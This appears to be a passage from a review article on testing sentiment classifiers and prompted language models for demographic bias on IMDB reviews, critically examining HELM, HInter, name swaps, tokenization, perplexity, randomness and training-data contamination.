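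These are rates, unlike BiasFinder's totals, but they still depend on how many versions each test case has. A test case with five nationalities has ten pairs that could differ, while one with three age groups has three. This alone may explain part of the variation between types of bias.

Paraphrasing exposed additional failures. On average, about 118 of the original test cases failed per classifier, another 51 failed only after a change of wording, and 8 failed only after a change of structure. For example, "He immersed himself in coding" and its female counterpart got the same result, but the male and female versions beginning "Immersed in coding" got different results. The researchers conclude that linguistic variety uncovers hidden bias, but the additional failures may equally mean that many pairs lie close to the cutoff, where almost any rewording can push some of them across. Under either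 explanation, more attempts will produce more failures. Seshadri and colleagues found similar instability when they reworded fixed templates.

The language models also made mistakes. An automatic filter removed sentences that the models returned unchanged, usually because they didn't mention the group. Two of the researchers then read the remaining cases and discarded 635 more. They report a total of 2,248 discarded, but the 1,279 they report for the earlier stage and these 635 add up to only 1,914.

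Some faulty pairs evidently survived, because they appear among the printed examples that more than one classifier failed. In one pair, the first version has a blind student who makes "tactile" paintings, and the second has an autistic student who makes "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is praise, so a higher score for that version would be reasonable. In another pair, a Ramadan celebration moves from a mosque to a church, and soup replaces the biryani. A classifier may respond to the change of food, the oddity of celebrating Ramadan in a church, or the religion, and the test can't distinguish these causes.

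Language models can also rewrite existing tests to resemble a particular kind of text. *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models* (2025) adapted the Equity Evaluation Corpus and another set of templates to resemble Twitter posts and Wikipedia discussions. The adapted tests gave estimates of bias closer to those from real text. Nobody seems to have tried this with film reviews, where it could add the verdict on the film that the original templates lack.

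## Prompted language models on edited reviews

The five classifiers in BiasFinder were all trained on labelled IMDB reviews. A prompted model is given at most a few labelled examples in its instructions, so the effect of names and gender words on its predictions comes mostly from its general training.

### Gender words, names and dialect in HELM

In 2022, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) to compare many models on the same tasks. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee) describes the first round, which covered 30 models from 12 providers. Labelling IMDB reviews was one of the 16 core tasks.

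HELM tested fairness by editing the reviews. It swapped gendered pronouns and words such as "grandfather" and "grandmother", and replaced first names and surnames with ones associated with another group. It also replaced standard American English words with African American English equivalents, which changes the apparent author rather than the people in the film. In one printed example, "what is the" becomes "wht is da", so a model that handles misspellings badly may fail for reasons unrelated to dialect. HELM made every possible replacement, which its designers knew was unrealistic and expected to overstate any unfairness.

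The main fairness score is a worst case. A review counts as correct only if the model labels every version of it correctly, including the unedited one. If $x_{ij}$ is version $j$ of review $i$, $y$ is the predicted label and $t_i$ is the correct one,

$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_j \mathbf{1}[y(x_{ij}) = t_i]$$

Worst-case accuracy counts a review as correct only if the model labels every version of it correctly, so gains on some reviews can't hide losses on others. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an edit makes 10 of its right answers wrong and 10 of its wrong answers right. Accuracy on the edited reviews is still 95%, but worst-case accuracy is 94%. The measure's drawbacks are that it can never exceed ordinary accuracy, tends to fall with more versions, and doesn't show which group the model treated worse.

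The most accurate models labelled about 95% of the unedited IMDB reviews correctly. The demographic edits lowered the accuracy of one of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, by less than one percentage point. A set of typing errors (lower-case text, common misspellings and extra spaces), which serves as a rough control, also lowered it by less than one point. The same errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-NeoX, a smaller open model, from 94.8% to 91.2%.

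Bommasani and colleagues report that more accurate models were generally fairer, with some large exceptions. IMDB may be an easy test. The demographic edits reduced text-davinci-002's accuracy at recognising toxic comments from 66.8% to 46.3%. But its accuracy on the original comments was not far above chance, and a model that is close to guessing will rarely be right on every version of a comment, so much of that fall could have happened with any edit.

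These results are dated, since all 30 models are from 2022 or earlier. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) introduced a smaller benchmark that covers only capabilities, and renamed the original benchmark HELM Classic. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project since 1 June 2026, and its leaderboards accept no new evaluations. The code is still available, so anyone could run the IMDB test on a current model, although parts of the code may break as outside services change.

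### Swapping two identity words at once

*HInter* counts changed labels directly, using metamorphic testing, the method behind BiasFinder. It focuses on intersectional bias, which is bias against people who belong to two groups at once, such as Black women. A model might show no bias when tested separately on references to women and to Black people, but still show bias when a review refers to Black women.

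The program takes its replacement words from an annotated collection of 150,000 social media posts. Its lists contain 116 words for race, 230 for gender and 98 for body. When a review contains words from two of these lists, the program creates three edited versions: two that each swap one of the words, and one that swaps both. It then compares the model's label for each version with its label for the original.

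Before counting a result, HInter checks the grammar of the edit. A parser identifies each word's part of speech and its role in the sentence, and the program rejects an edit that changes this structure, such as one that puts "him" where "his" should be. It allows added words, so "man" can become "disabled man". The check rejected about 98% of 132 million edits to film reviews and legal texts.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on all 50,000 IMDB reviews, with three labelled examples in the prompt. Both models had F1 scores of about 93%. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

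| Model | Double swaps that changed the label | Share of these changes that neither single swap caused | Such changes as a share of all double swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.12% | 28.03% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 | 3.52% | 28.38% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline figure, 14.61%, is much higher because it also covers four collections of legal texts. GPT-3.5 changed its answer after 91% of double swaps in European Union laws, where it had to choose among 100 topics and was often wrong even before the swaps. Film reviews have only two labels and mostly express clear opinions, so the model's answer is less likely to change.

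These are shares of edits, not of reviews, so a few unstable reviews could account for much of the total, as with BiasFinder's pairs. Across all five collections, 39.88% of the original texts had at least one double swap that changed the answer, far more than 14.61%. The published rates for single swaps combine film reviews with legal texts, so they can't show whether double swaps in IMDB reviews changed more labels than single ones.

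HInter's researchers call a change "hidden" if it appears only after both swaps, and conclude that testing one attribute at a time is not enough. That is sound practical advice. But a hidden change doesn't require any special reaction to the combination. Suppose a review has a logit of 0.5 and each swap lowers it by 0.3:

$$0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2 \qquad\qquad 0.5 - 0.3 - 0.3 = -0.1$$

The label stays positive after either swap alone and becomes negative after both, even though swapping the second word shifts the logit by the same amount with or without the first swap. Finding a true interaction would require scores instead of labels, to check whether the double swap moved the logit by more than the two single swaps combined.

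### From "cute" to "manly"

The two printed IMDB examples raise doubts about what the edits measure. One comes from a review of *The Aristocats*, Disney's cartoon about a family of cats. The reviewer calls the film "so funny and cute" and says not many people have seen it. HInter changes "people" to "non-masculine people" and "cute" to "manly". GPT-3.5's label changes from positive to negative only when both edits are made.

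HInter classes "cute" as a word about someone's body, but here it is praise for a film. "So funny and manly" is an odd description of *The Aristocats* and may not be a compliment, so a less favourable prediction could be reasonable regardless of what the model associates with masculinity.

In the other example, a reviewer praises "people who make the world laugh" and remarks that British moviegoers will recognise one of the actors. The double swap changes the people to trans women and the British moviegoers to Pakistani ones, and GPT-3.5's label changes from negative to positive. HInter doesn't check the star rating, so the new label may be the correct one.

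The two swapped words refer to different things in both examples. The comedians become trans women and the moviegoers become Pakistani, so no one in that review is both. In the *Aristocats* review, one word describes the audience and the other describes the film. These edits may show what happens when a review mentions two groups, or one group and a strange adjective, but they don't test how the model treats a person who belongs to two groups.

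Two examples are too few to estimate how many of the edits are faulty, but the grammar check would not remove edits like these, since "cute" and "manly" are both adjectives and fit the same place in the sentence. The researchers also inspected the word pairs by hand, but a pair that works when describing a person can fail when describing a cartoon.

Their other evidence of quality comes only from legal texts, which they chose because such texts are longer and more complex than IMDB reviews. They ran originals and edits through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker, and found average scores of 78.73% for the originals and 79.50% for the double swaps. Reviewers write more loosely than lawyers, so a parser may make different mistakes on their sentences. Good grammar also doesn't guarantee that an edit preserves the reviewer's opinion.

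The 7.12% and 3.52% are therefore better read as sensitivity to this set of word changes than as rates of discrimination.

### Newer models on other kinds of text

In *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025) made 21 variants of each of 100 texts by adding descriptions of race, gender, sexual orientation or age. The added description changed the label in 17.95% of the 2,100 variants for Mistral 7B, 30.19% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.00% for Nemotron 8B.

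These rates are several times as high as HInter's, but the 100 texts tested may include few or no movie reviews. The paper describes them only as sentiment-analysis material from METAL, an earlier framework for testing language models. The models could also answer "neutral" or "mixed", so their answers could change in more ways than with IMDB's two labels.

The set-up also differed in that each model, before answering, received four online comments that a search program had selected for their similarity to the text. Adding a demographic description changed the number of toxic comments among the four in 28.52% of cases. Descriptions of race accounted for 47% of these cases and for 47 to 50% of the changed sentiment labels. Oliveira and colleagues infer from this similarity that the retrieved comments were the main cause of the changed labels.

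The pattern would look much the same if a large share of the 21 descriptions concerned race. All the reported results include retrieved comments. Running the same models on the text alone would show directly whether retrieval increases the sensitivity.

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 chat messages such as "I'm so tired" rather than on movie reviews. The study is useful here because it compares demographic edits with two edits that should make no difference: replacing a word with a synonym and swapping adjacent letters. The table shows how often each edit changed the model's answer in an unexpected way.

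| Model | Labelled examples in the prompt | Demographic edit | Synonym | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 14% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | one | 16% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | several | 14% | 12% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | none | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | one | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | several | 10% | 16% | 8% |

The averages are 13% for demographic edits, 15% for synonyms and 14% for swapped letters. These differences are negligible, since one message out of 50 is two percentage points. GPT-4o therefore seems about as sensitive to any small edit as it is to demographic ones. A reader who saw only the results for demographic edits might instead conclude that it is biased in one message out of seven.

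Racharak and colleagues nevertheless see possible gender stereotyping in some of the changes. "The traffic is heavy" was classified as negative, while "She thinks the traffic is heavy" was classified as neutral. But the edit also turns a complaint into a report of someone else's opinion, which a reader could fairly call neutral. The paper doesn't give a result for "He thinks the traffic is heavy", which would have been the natural comparison.

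No one seems to have published a test of the leading models of 2026 on edited IMDB reviews. Related work has moved to other tasks. *Belief-Sim* (2026), for instance, measures flip rates in three open models that simulate how susceptible different demographic groups are to misinformation. It cautions that a changed answer may not come from a stereotype, and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness.

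### Different answers to the same review

A prompted model usually chooses each word of its reply at random, with likelier words chosen more often, so its label for a review can change from one run to the next. Suppose a model labels a review positive with probability $p$, and an edit has no effect on $p$. The original and the edited review will still get different labels with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

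If a model labels a review positive with probability $p$, two independent runs on that review give different labels with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 2% if $p$ is 0.99, 18% if it is 0.9 and 50% if it is 0.5. A model that chose between two labels at random, with equal probability, for one review in seven and was perfectly consistent on the rest would have a flip rate of 7.1%, the same as GPT-3.5's in HInter, even if identity words had no effect on its predictions.

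Researchers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes the model favour its likeliest word more strongly. With two possible labels, a logit of $z$ and a temperature of $T$, the probability of a positive label is

$$p_T = \sigma(z/T)$$

At the standard temperature of 1, a review with a logit of 0.2 gets a positive label 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, it gets one 88% of the time, and two runs still disagree 21% of the time. For a review with a logit of 2, the same change raises the rate from 88% to nearly 100%. A low temperature removes nearly all the variation except in borderline reviews, where a small demographic effect is most likely to change the label.

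Oliveira and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 and acknowledge that some randomness remains, but they don't measure how much. HInter's researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely word. Even then, a commercial service can return different answers, because tiny numerical differences between runs can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and because the provider may update the model. The researchers limited their GPT-3.5 testing to about a day because of possible updates. They report no repeated runs of the unedited reviews.

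HInter's figures do rule out one simple explanation. If every answer had the same independent 7.12% chance of differing from the original's, both single-swap versions would usually agree with the original even when the double-swap version did not:

$$(1 - 0.0712)^2 \approx 0.86$$

About 86% of the label changes would then be hidden, but the actual figure is 28%, so the changes evidently cluster in particular reviews. The model may be reacting consistently to certain words, but borderline reviews would produce clusters too. A fluke in the original answer could also make all the edits look biased, because HInter obtains that answer once and compares every edited version with it.

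The accuracy figures in Racharak and colleagues' study hint at how large the variation can be. They apparently submitted the same 50 unedited messages again for each type of edit. With several examples in the prompt, Gemini got between 44 and 46 of them right. If the messages and prompts were indeed identical, at least two answers out of 50 changed when nobody had edited anything. The same model changed 5 answers after a demographic edit. (GPT-4o's counts vary as well, but the highest always belongs to the same type of edit, which suggests a cause other than chance.)

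A tester could easily measure this variation on IMDB by submitting each unedited review several times and counting how often the labels disagree, much as Kohankhaki and colleagues repeated their template experiments five times. With open models, a tester can avoid the problem almost entirely by reading the label probabilities directly.

### Reviews the model may have seen before

The IMDB dataset has been publicly available since 2011, so a language model's training data may include the unedited test reviews and possibly their labels, an overlap researchers call contamination.

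Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, devised a way to detect whether a model was trained on a dataset without access to the training data. For each of ten items from the dataset's training or test portion, they give the model the dataset's name and the first part of the item, and ask it to write the rest word for word. If the model reproduces one item exactly, or two almost exactly, they count that portion as contaminated. The best version of their method agreed with human experts in 92 to 100% of cases.

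GPT-4 showed signs of contamination with the test portions of three datasets. These contain news articles, news summaries and short reasoning puzzles, so the finding shows that contamination happens but doesn't establish that it happened with IMDB. The method also looks for recited text, so it could miss a model that can't recite a review but retains a vague association between the review's wording and the right label.

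A model can also predict a review's verdict without the review's text, using what it learned about the film in training. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on multiple-choice questions about films, giving them only the title and year. They answered 39 to 41% correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The questions covered the films' content, not their quality, but a model trained on descriptions of a film's plot was probably also trained on descriptions of its critical reception.

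*Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) treats a model's prior knowledge of films as contamination in a different IMDb dataset, made up of plot synopses and scores. It counts a film as memorised if GPT-4 can name it from the synopsis, and prepares anonymised summaries for comparison. Anonymising reviews would also make sense, since changing "he" to "she" leaves the film's title in place.

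If a model remembers that a review is positive, this could hide the effect of a name swap on its prediction. Suppose the text of a lukewarm review gives a logit of 0.3 for positive sentiment, and the swap lowers it by 0.5 to -0.2, which changes the predicted label to negative. Memory might add 3 to the logit both before and after the swap, so that it falls from 3.3 to 2.8 and the label stays positive.

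| | Original logit | Edited logit | Original score | Edited score | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | positive, negative |
| Text and memory | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.96 | 0.94 | positive, positive |

The name has the same effect on the logit in both rows, but the memory keeps the label from changing and shrinks the sentiment shift from 0.12 to 0.02. The model could then pass a test on old IMDB reviews and fail on a review that somebody posted this morning. If a share $c$ of the test reviews never change label because the model remembers them, and the flip rate on unfamiliar reviews is $r$, the test will show

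$$(1-c)\,r$$

If GPT-3.5 had memorised half the reviews, its 7.12% rate would correspond to about 14% on new ones. Nobody knows the actual memorised fraction $c$ for IMDB, so this only illustrates how far off the published rates could be.

Contamination can also make a demographic reference appear to affect predicted sentiment when it does not. Replacing a star's name or several gender words may stop the model from recognising the review. If the model then judges the text on its own, the label may change even though the new words have no effect of their own. A control edit that disrupts the text equally would help to separate lost recognition from a real demographic effect.

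HELM offers some indirect evidence that models don't rely on memory alone. Besides the demographic edits, it used IMDB reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the correct label. A model that only repeated memorised labels would get every rewritten review wrong. GLM, the most accurate model on IMDB, fell from 95.6% to 86.9% accuracy on these reviews, so its predictions usually matched the new text. However, a reversed opinion is strong evidence against a memorised label, while a changed first name provides almost no such evidence. Memorisation too weak to determine the prediction for a rewritten review could therefore still hide the effect of a name.

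Running the same name swaps on reviews written before and after the model's training data ends would best show whether familiarity has kept the IMDB flip rates low. The newer reviews would preferably be of films released after that date, and both sets would need similar shares of mixed reviews.

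## What a name carries besides a demographic group

Reviewers who praise an actor nearly always give the actor's name but seldom mention race, religion or nationality. Researchers can therefore change a person's apparent group by swapping the name, without inserting words like "White" that reviewers rarely use. But besides gender, "Jake" and "Julia" differ in how often they appear in a language model's training text, in the words that appear next to them, and possibly in how many pieces the model splits them into. If the name belongs to a star, swapping it also removes a clue about how good the film is.

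### Names as stand-ins

The method comes from research on hiring, in which researchers send employers matching applications under different names. In the best-known of these experiments, published in 2004, applicants with White-sounding names received roughly 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, as Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) recall in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*

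A name is a poor guide to a person's gender or race. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of software that infers these from names, which checked the software's guesses against what nearly 20,000 journal article authors reported about themselves. Error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. The software misclassified people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75% of the time, but those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean less than 10% of the time.

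A name swap in a film review requires less, because the name only has to suggest the intended group, but which group it suggests still depends on place and time. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, so a name taken from a list of American women's names could suggest a man in a review of an Italian film.

Names also suggest social class. Gaddis (2017) found that survey respondents were less likely to perceive a name as black if highly educated black mothers favour it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated black mothers do, as with DaShawn and Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also signal a lower class. Using data from five surveys, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) found that racially distinctive names signal both race or ethnicity and social class. Class associations can also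 arise without any difference in race. Gautam and colleagues note that people in Germany associate the name Kevin with a lower social class.

Some researchers still defend using names to signal race. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used public records and an audit with many aliases to test whether people respond to anything in a name besides race. Researchers can also use published ratings to choose names more carefully. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, Elder and Hayes (2023) provide ratings of perceived race for 1,000 American first names, and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them.

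All this evidence concerns human readers. A sentiment classifier may have learned similar associations between names and social class from text, but a survey can't show whether it did.

### When the name belongs to a star

Many of the names in film reviews are famous, a complication that job applications mostly lack. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a classifier trained on movie reviews that had large positive weights for "spielberg" and "masterpiece" and large negative weights for "seagal" and "boring". Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so his name helps predict a rating even though, unlike "masterpiece", it expresses no opinion.

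Suppose that 70% of the reviews that mention a certain director are positive, in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If the name and the rest of the text provide independent evidence, the best prediction adds their logits:

$$g(\text{review}) = g(\text{rest of the text}) + \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx g(\text{rest of the text}) + 0.85$$

The logit of a mildly negative review then rises from −0.5 to 0.35, which moves its score from 0.38 to 0.59 and its label from negative to positive. Using the name makes the classifier right more often about the star rating, but here the new label misrepresents what the reviewer wrote. Training on IMDB encourages this use of the name because the labels come from star ratings.

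Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, showed how few reviews are needed to create such an association. They trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on short excerpts from IMDB reviews, some of which they had edited so that one arbitrarily chosen actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. These names occurred in 0.3% of the training reviews. The researchers then inserted the same names into test reviews and measured the model's accuracy.

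| Correct label | Actor planted in positive reviews | Original actor | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

With the wrong actor in the cast, the model did only slightly better than chance on positive reviews and worse than chance on negative ones. Eshuijs and colleagues replaced men only with men and women only with women, so gender can't explain the change. A real actor's reputation is less clear-cut than a planted one, because almost every actor appears in some good films and some bad ones. The effect weakened but persisted when the planted actor appeared in both positive and negative reviews. The excerpts were also only about two sentences long, so the model had little other information to use.

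In a demographic test, replacing a famous man's name with an unknown woman's removes his reputation along with his gender. If his name added 0.85 logits to the predicted sentiment, the swap would look like a substantial penalty for women. Asyrofi and colleagues' BiasFinder largely avoids this problem by replacing the original name in every version and comparing ordinary male names with ordinary female ones. HELM includes the unedited review in its worst-case score, so some of the errors it counts may come from losing a famous name.

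### Three measures of name sensitivity

In addition to the toxicity results described earlier, Prabhakaran and colleagues tested a sentiment model that scores text from −1 to +1. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained "he," "she" or a related pronoun. They then replaced the pronoun with each name in a list of controversial public figures, which they compiled based on how often people edit the figures' Wikipedia pages.

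Let $X$ be the set of comments, $N$ the set of names and $x_n$ the comment $x$ with name $n$ in place of the pronoun. The first measure applies to a single name and the other two to the whole list:

$$\text{ScoreSens}(n) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left[f(x_n) - f(x)\right]$$

$$\text{ScoreDev} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \underset{n \in N}{\text{SD}}\; f(x_n)$$

$$\text{ScoreRange} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left[\max_{n \in N} f(x_n) - \min_{n \in N} f(x_n)\right]$$

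ScoreSens is the mean signed change in score when a name replaces the pronoun, so it shows whether the name tends to raise or lower scores. ScoreDev is the typical standard deviation of scores across names within a comment, and ScoreRange is the difference between the highest and lowest of those scores.

In the paper's opening example, the sentence "I hate ___" gets a sentiment score of −0.10 with Katy Perry, −0.30 with Justin Timberlake, −0.40 with Taylor Swift and −0.60 with Rihanna. The range is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. Timberlake scores slightly above the three women's average of −0.37, but this doesn't show that the model favours men, because the women's scores differ from one another by as much as 0.50.

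Across the four sources, ScoreDev was between 0.070 and 0.083, and ScoreRange between 0.36 and 0.42. In a typical comment, the choice of name could move the sentiment score by about a fifth of the scale. This is much larger than the average shifts of 0.002 to 0.017 in Jentzsch and Turan's IMDB experiment, but the comments are much shorter than film reviews, and ScoreRange compares the two most extreme names on a list of controversial people.

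ScoreRange also grows with the number of names on the list. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3 standard deviations with ten names and 5 with a hundred. ScoreDev doesn't tend to grow this way, so it is the better measure for comparing studies.

Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that some names should change the score, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" express very different opinions. Their list of controversial names makes such cases more likely, and results from it can't show whether a score changed because of what the model has learned about the person or because the name is unfamiliar or foreign.

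### Politicians under real and invented names

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, added the missing comparison between real names and invented names that fit the same demographic group. They placed the names of 1,319 politicians in 450 sentences from news reports and asked seven prompted models, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the person named. For each politician, they also had GPT-4 invent a name that fitted the same gender, birth year and country.

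They measured inconsistency with entropy, which is zero when every name in a sentence gets the same label and rises as the labels become more mixed. If $p_{i\ell}$ is the share of names that get label $\ell$ in sentence $i$, the inconsistency over $m$ sentences is

$$\text{IC} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell} p_{i\ell}\log p_{i\ell}$$

Every model gave inconsistent labels in every language. On average, the labels were more favourable for politicians of the left and centre than for those of the right and far right. Larger models had stronger leanings. With the invented names, most of these political differences disappeared, inconsistency fell and accuracy rose slightly.

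This is good evidence that known individuals shift predictions, because the invented names kept the demographic cues but not the reputations. The remaining differences were small. Women's names scored 0.03 above the average and men's 0.01 below it, while Russian and other non-Western names scored lower than Western ones. These differences may be demographic, though a made-up Russian name is probably also less familiar to most of the models than a made-up American one.

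*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) extended this work to 16 models, with 984 politicians as well as countries and companies. GPT-5.1 wrote the test sentences, in which the wording alone should determine the label. The political pattern reappeared and was again stronger in larger models, but training models to follow instructions weakened it. Sentiment was only one of the tasks, and none of the texts were film reviews. Prompted models that associate a senator's name with positive or negative sentiment probably do the same with names like Steven Seagal's, but nobody seems to have tried the invented-name comparison with actors and directors.

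### How unexpected a name is

Names that don't belong to anyone famous could still affect a classifier by being rare. Barriere and Cifuentes (2024) tested this in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, using 8,891 English tweets. For each tweet, they made 50 versions per country with common names from that country, then ran them through widely used classifiers for sentiment, emotion, hate speech and offensive language.

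They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a model like BERT, the calculation hides one token at a time and checks how much probability the model assigns to the hidden token $w_i$, given the rest of the sentence $S_{\setminus i}$:

$$\log \text{perplexity}(S) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\log P(w_i \mid S_{\setminus i})$$

The table shows some of the sentiment results. The second column is the change in the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative", apparently in percentage points. The next two columns show the percentage change in the number of tweets with each label. The last column is the correlation between perplexity and the positive score across versions of the same tweet.

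| Country of the names | Positive minus negative | Negative labels | Positive labels | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.35 | +5.0% | −4.9% | −0.18 |
| United Kingdom | −1.43 | +5.4% | −4.6% | −0.18 |
| France | −1.58 | +7.7% | −4.0% | −0.11 |
| Poland | −2.02 | +3.4% | −6.3% | −0.12 |
| Morocco | −2.04 | +4.2% | −5.2% | −0.08 |
| Spain | −2.46 | +6.0% | −6.5% | −0.14 |
| India | −2.70 | +7.9% | −4.4% | −0.12 |

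Names from every country lowered the predicted sentiment, even American ones. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that inserting random names makes tweets slightly unnatural, so only the differences between countries are informative. Names from English-speaking countries lowered sentiment the least, as measured by the change in probability. The pattern is less consistent for the predicted labels, where Indian names removed fewer positive labels than British ones and Polish names added the fewest negative labels.

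Barriere and Cifuentes argue that a name's frequency in pretraining "directly impacts" how positive the prediction is, and that this puts people with non-English names at a great disadvantage. Less expected names did get lower positive scores for every country. But the overall correlation is only −0.14, so perplexity accounts for roughly 2% (the correlation squared) of the variation in positive scores among versions of the same tweet.

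The figures for individual countries compare names from the same country, so they help explain why one British name scores higher than another, but they don't establish why British names score higher than Indian ones. To test whether unfamiliarity explains much of the gap between countries, one would have to compare British and Indian names with equal perplexity and see how much of the gap remained. Barriere and Cifuentes don't report such a comparison, so their explanation is still a hypothesis.

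Rarity doesn't explain some of their other results well. Moroccan names raised the number of tweets labelled as angry by 60%, while Turkish names raised it by only 5%. Rarity alone is unlikely to produce such a difference, but a specific association with Moroccan names could. Familiar names weren't always an advantage either, since British names increased the number of tweets labelled as hate speech by 23.5%, compared with 2% for Moroccan names.

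### Names in one piece and names in several

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common names often have their own token, while rarer ones are split into several. In Nayeem and Rafiei's example, "Emily" is one token and "Emilee" is two, "Emi" and "lee".

The largest recent study of the question checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12. In a subset of 7,469 fairly common names with reliable demographic data, the study also counted how many were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

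| Names mostly given to | Single token in at least one tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.8% |
| Women | 25.7% |
| White people | 47.2% |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 46.4% |
| Black people | 17.6% |

The differences are not just due to rare or long names. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds that a Black-associated name is a single token were still 0.42 times those of a White-associated one. (The frequencies come from the voter register, and a name can be common in Florida and rare on the web.)

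Swapping a White man's name for a Black woman's usually changes the number of tokens as well. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) tried to separate the effect of token length from that of demographic group. They collected 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race or ethnicity, gender and token length, and put them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The right answer didn't depend on the name. For each name, they recorded how often a fine-tuned BERT model chose wrong answers containing particular words. When the person was called Nichelle, for instance, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457.

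Each name had a profile of error rates for hundreds of words. An and Rudinger tested whether they could tell two sets of names apart from these profiles alone. An accuracy near 50% would mean the model treated both sets alike. For most pairs of sets, accuracy was close to 100%. They could separate Black women's names from White women's names even when every name was a single token, and names of different token lengths even when race and gender were the same. One exception was single-token names of Asian men and women, which they couldn't tell apart. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

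Both token length and demographic group therefore seem to matter. The method shows that the model treats two sets of names differently, but not which set it treats worse, and the task didn't involve sentiment. The method also didn't control for name frequency, so even among single-token names, those of White women may be more common in the training text than those of Black women.

Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names matched on frequency, length and demographic group, in which one name was a single token and the other was two or three. They examined three models at an intermediate layer. Single-token names shifted probability towards favourable adjectives in prompts about fellowships, hiring and loans, but towards words like "worried" and "ill" in prompts about medical assessment. This suggests that a single-token name strengthens whatever judgement the task calls for, rather than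 simply making the text more positive. Some of the shifts had changed direction by the final layer, so the intermediate-layer results can't be read as shifts in the models' answers.

Another study found no effect of token length. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse tested small, locally run models. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five. Each model read a sentence with a blank, such as "___ is filling out taxes for 2025", and chose which of two first names fitted better. Across 300,000 answers, all five chose female and popular names more often, and four chose names typical of the 1980s more often than those typical of the 2010s. The abstract also reports a preference for White names, but two of the five models slightly tended the other way.

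Choosing a name for a sentence is a different task from rating the sentence, and choosing an older name is reasonable when the sentence is about somebody's 45th birthday. The study supports the idea that models respond to a name's popularity and the age it suggests, but gives no evidence that an unpopular name lowers predicted sentiment.

### If unfamiliarity is the cause, who bears the cost?

A classifier that lowers the score for every unfamiliar name, regardless of group, can still lower scores more often for some groups than for others, because groups differ in how many of their names are unfamiliar.

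Suppose that a film-review classifier lowers the logit by 0.1 whenever a name has more than one token and ignores everything else about the name. Suppose also that its tokenizer has the shares in the last table, so that 82.4% of Black-associated names and 52.8% of White-associated names get the penalty. The average gap between the groups is

$$0.1 \times (0.824 - 0.528) \approx 0.03$$

logits, or a little under 0.01 in the score of a lukewarm review. A test that compares names with equal numbers of tokens would find no gap at all, while a test with typical names from each group would find one. Both would be right. The first shows that race has no effect of its own in this classifier, and the second shows what happens to reviews that mention people with typical names.

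The cause still matters when choosing a fix. An and Rudinger argue that even if token length were the main cause, the unfairness would remain, but developers might have a technical remedy. One option is to replace every name with the same placeholder before classifying a review. This removes differences in familiarity, reputation and group, much as the invented names removed the politicians' reputations. It might also make a classifier less accurate on IMDB, where stars' names help to predict the rating.

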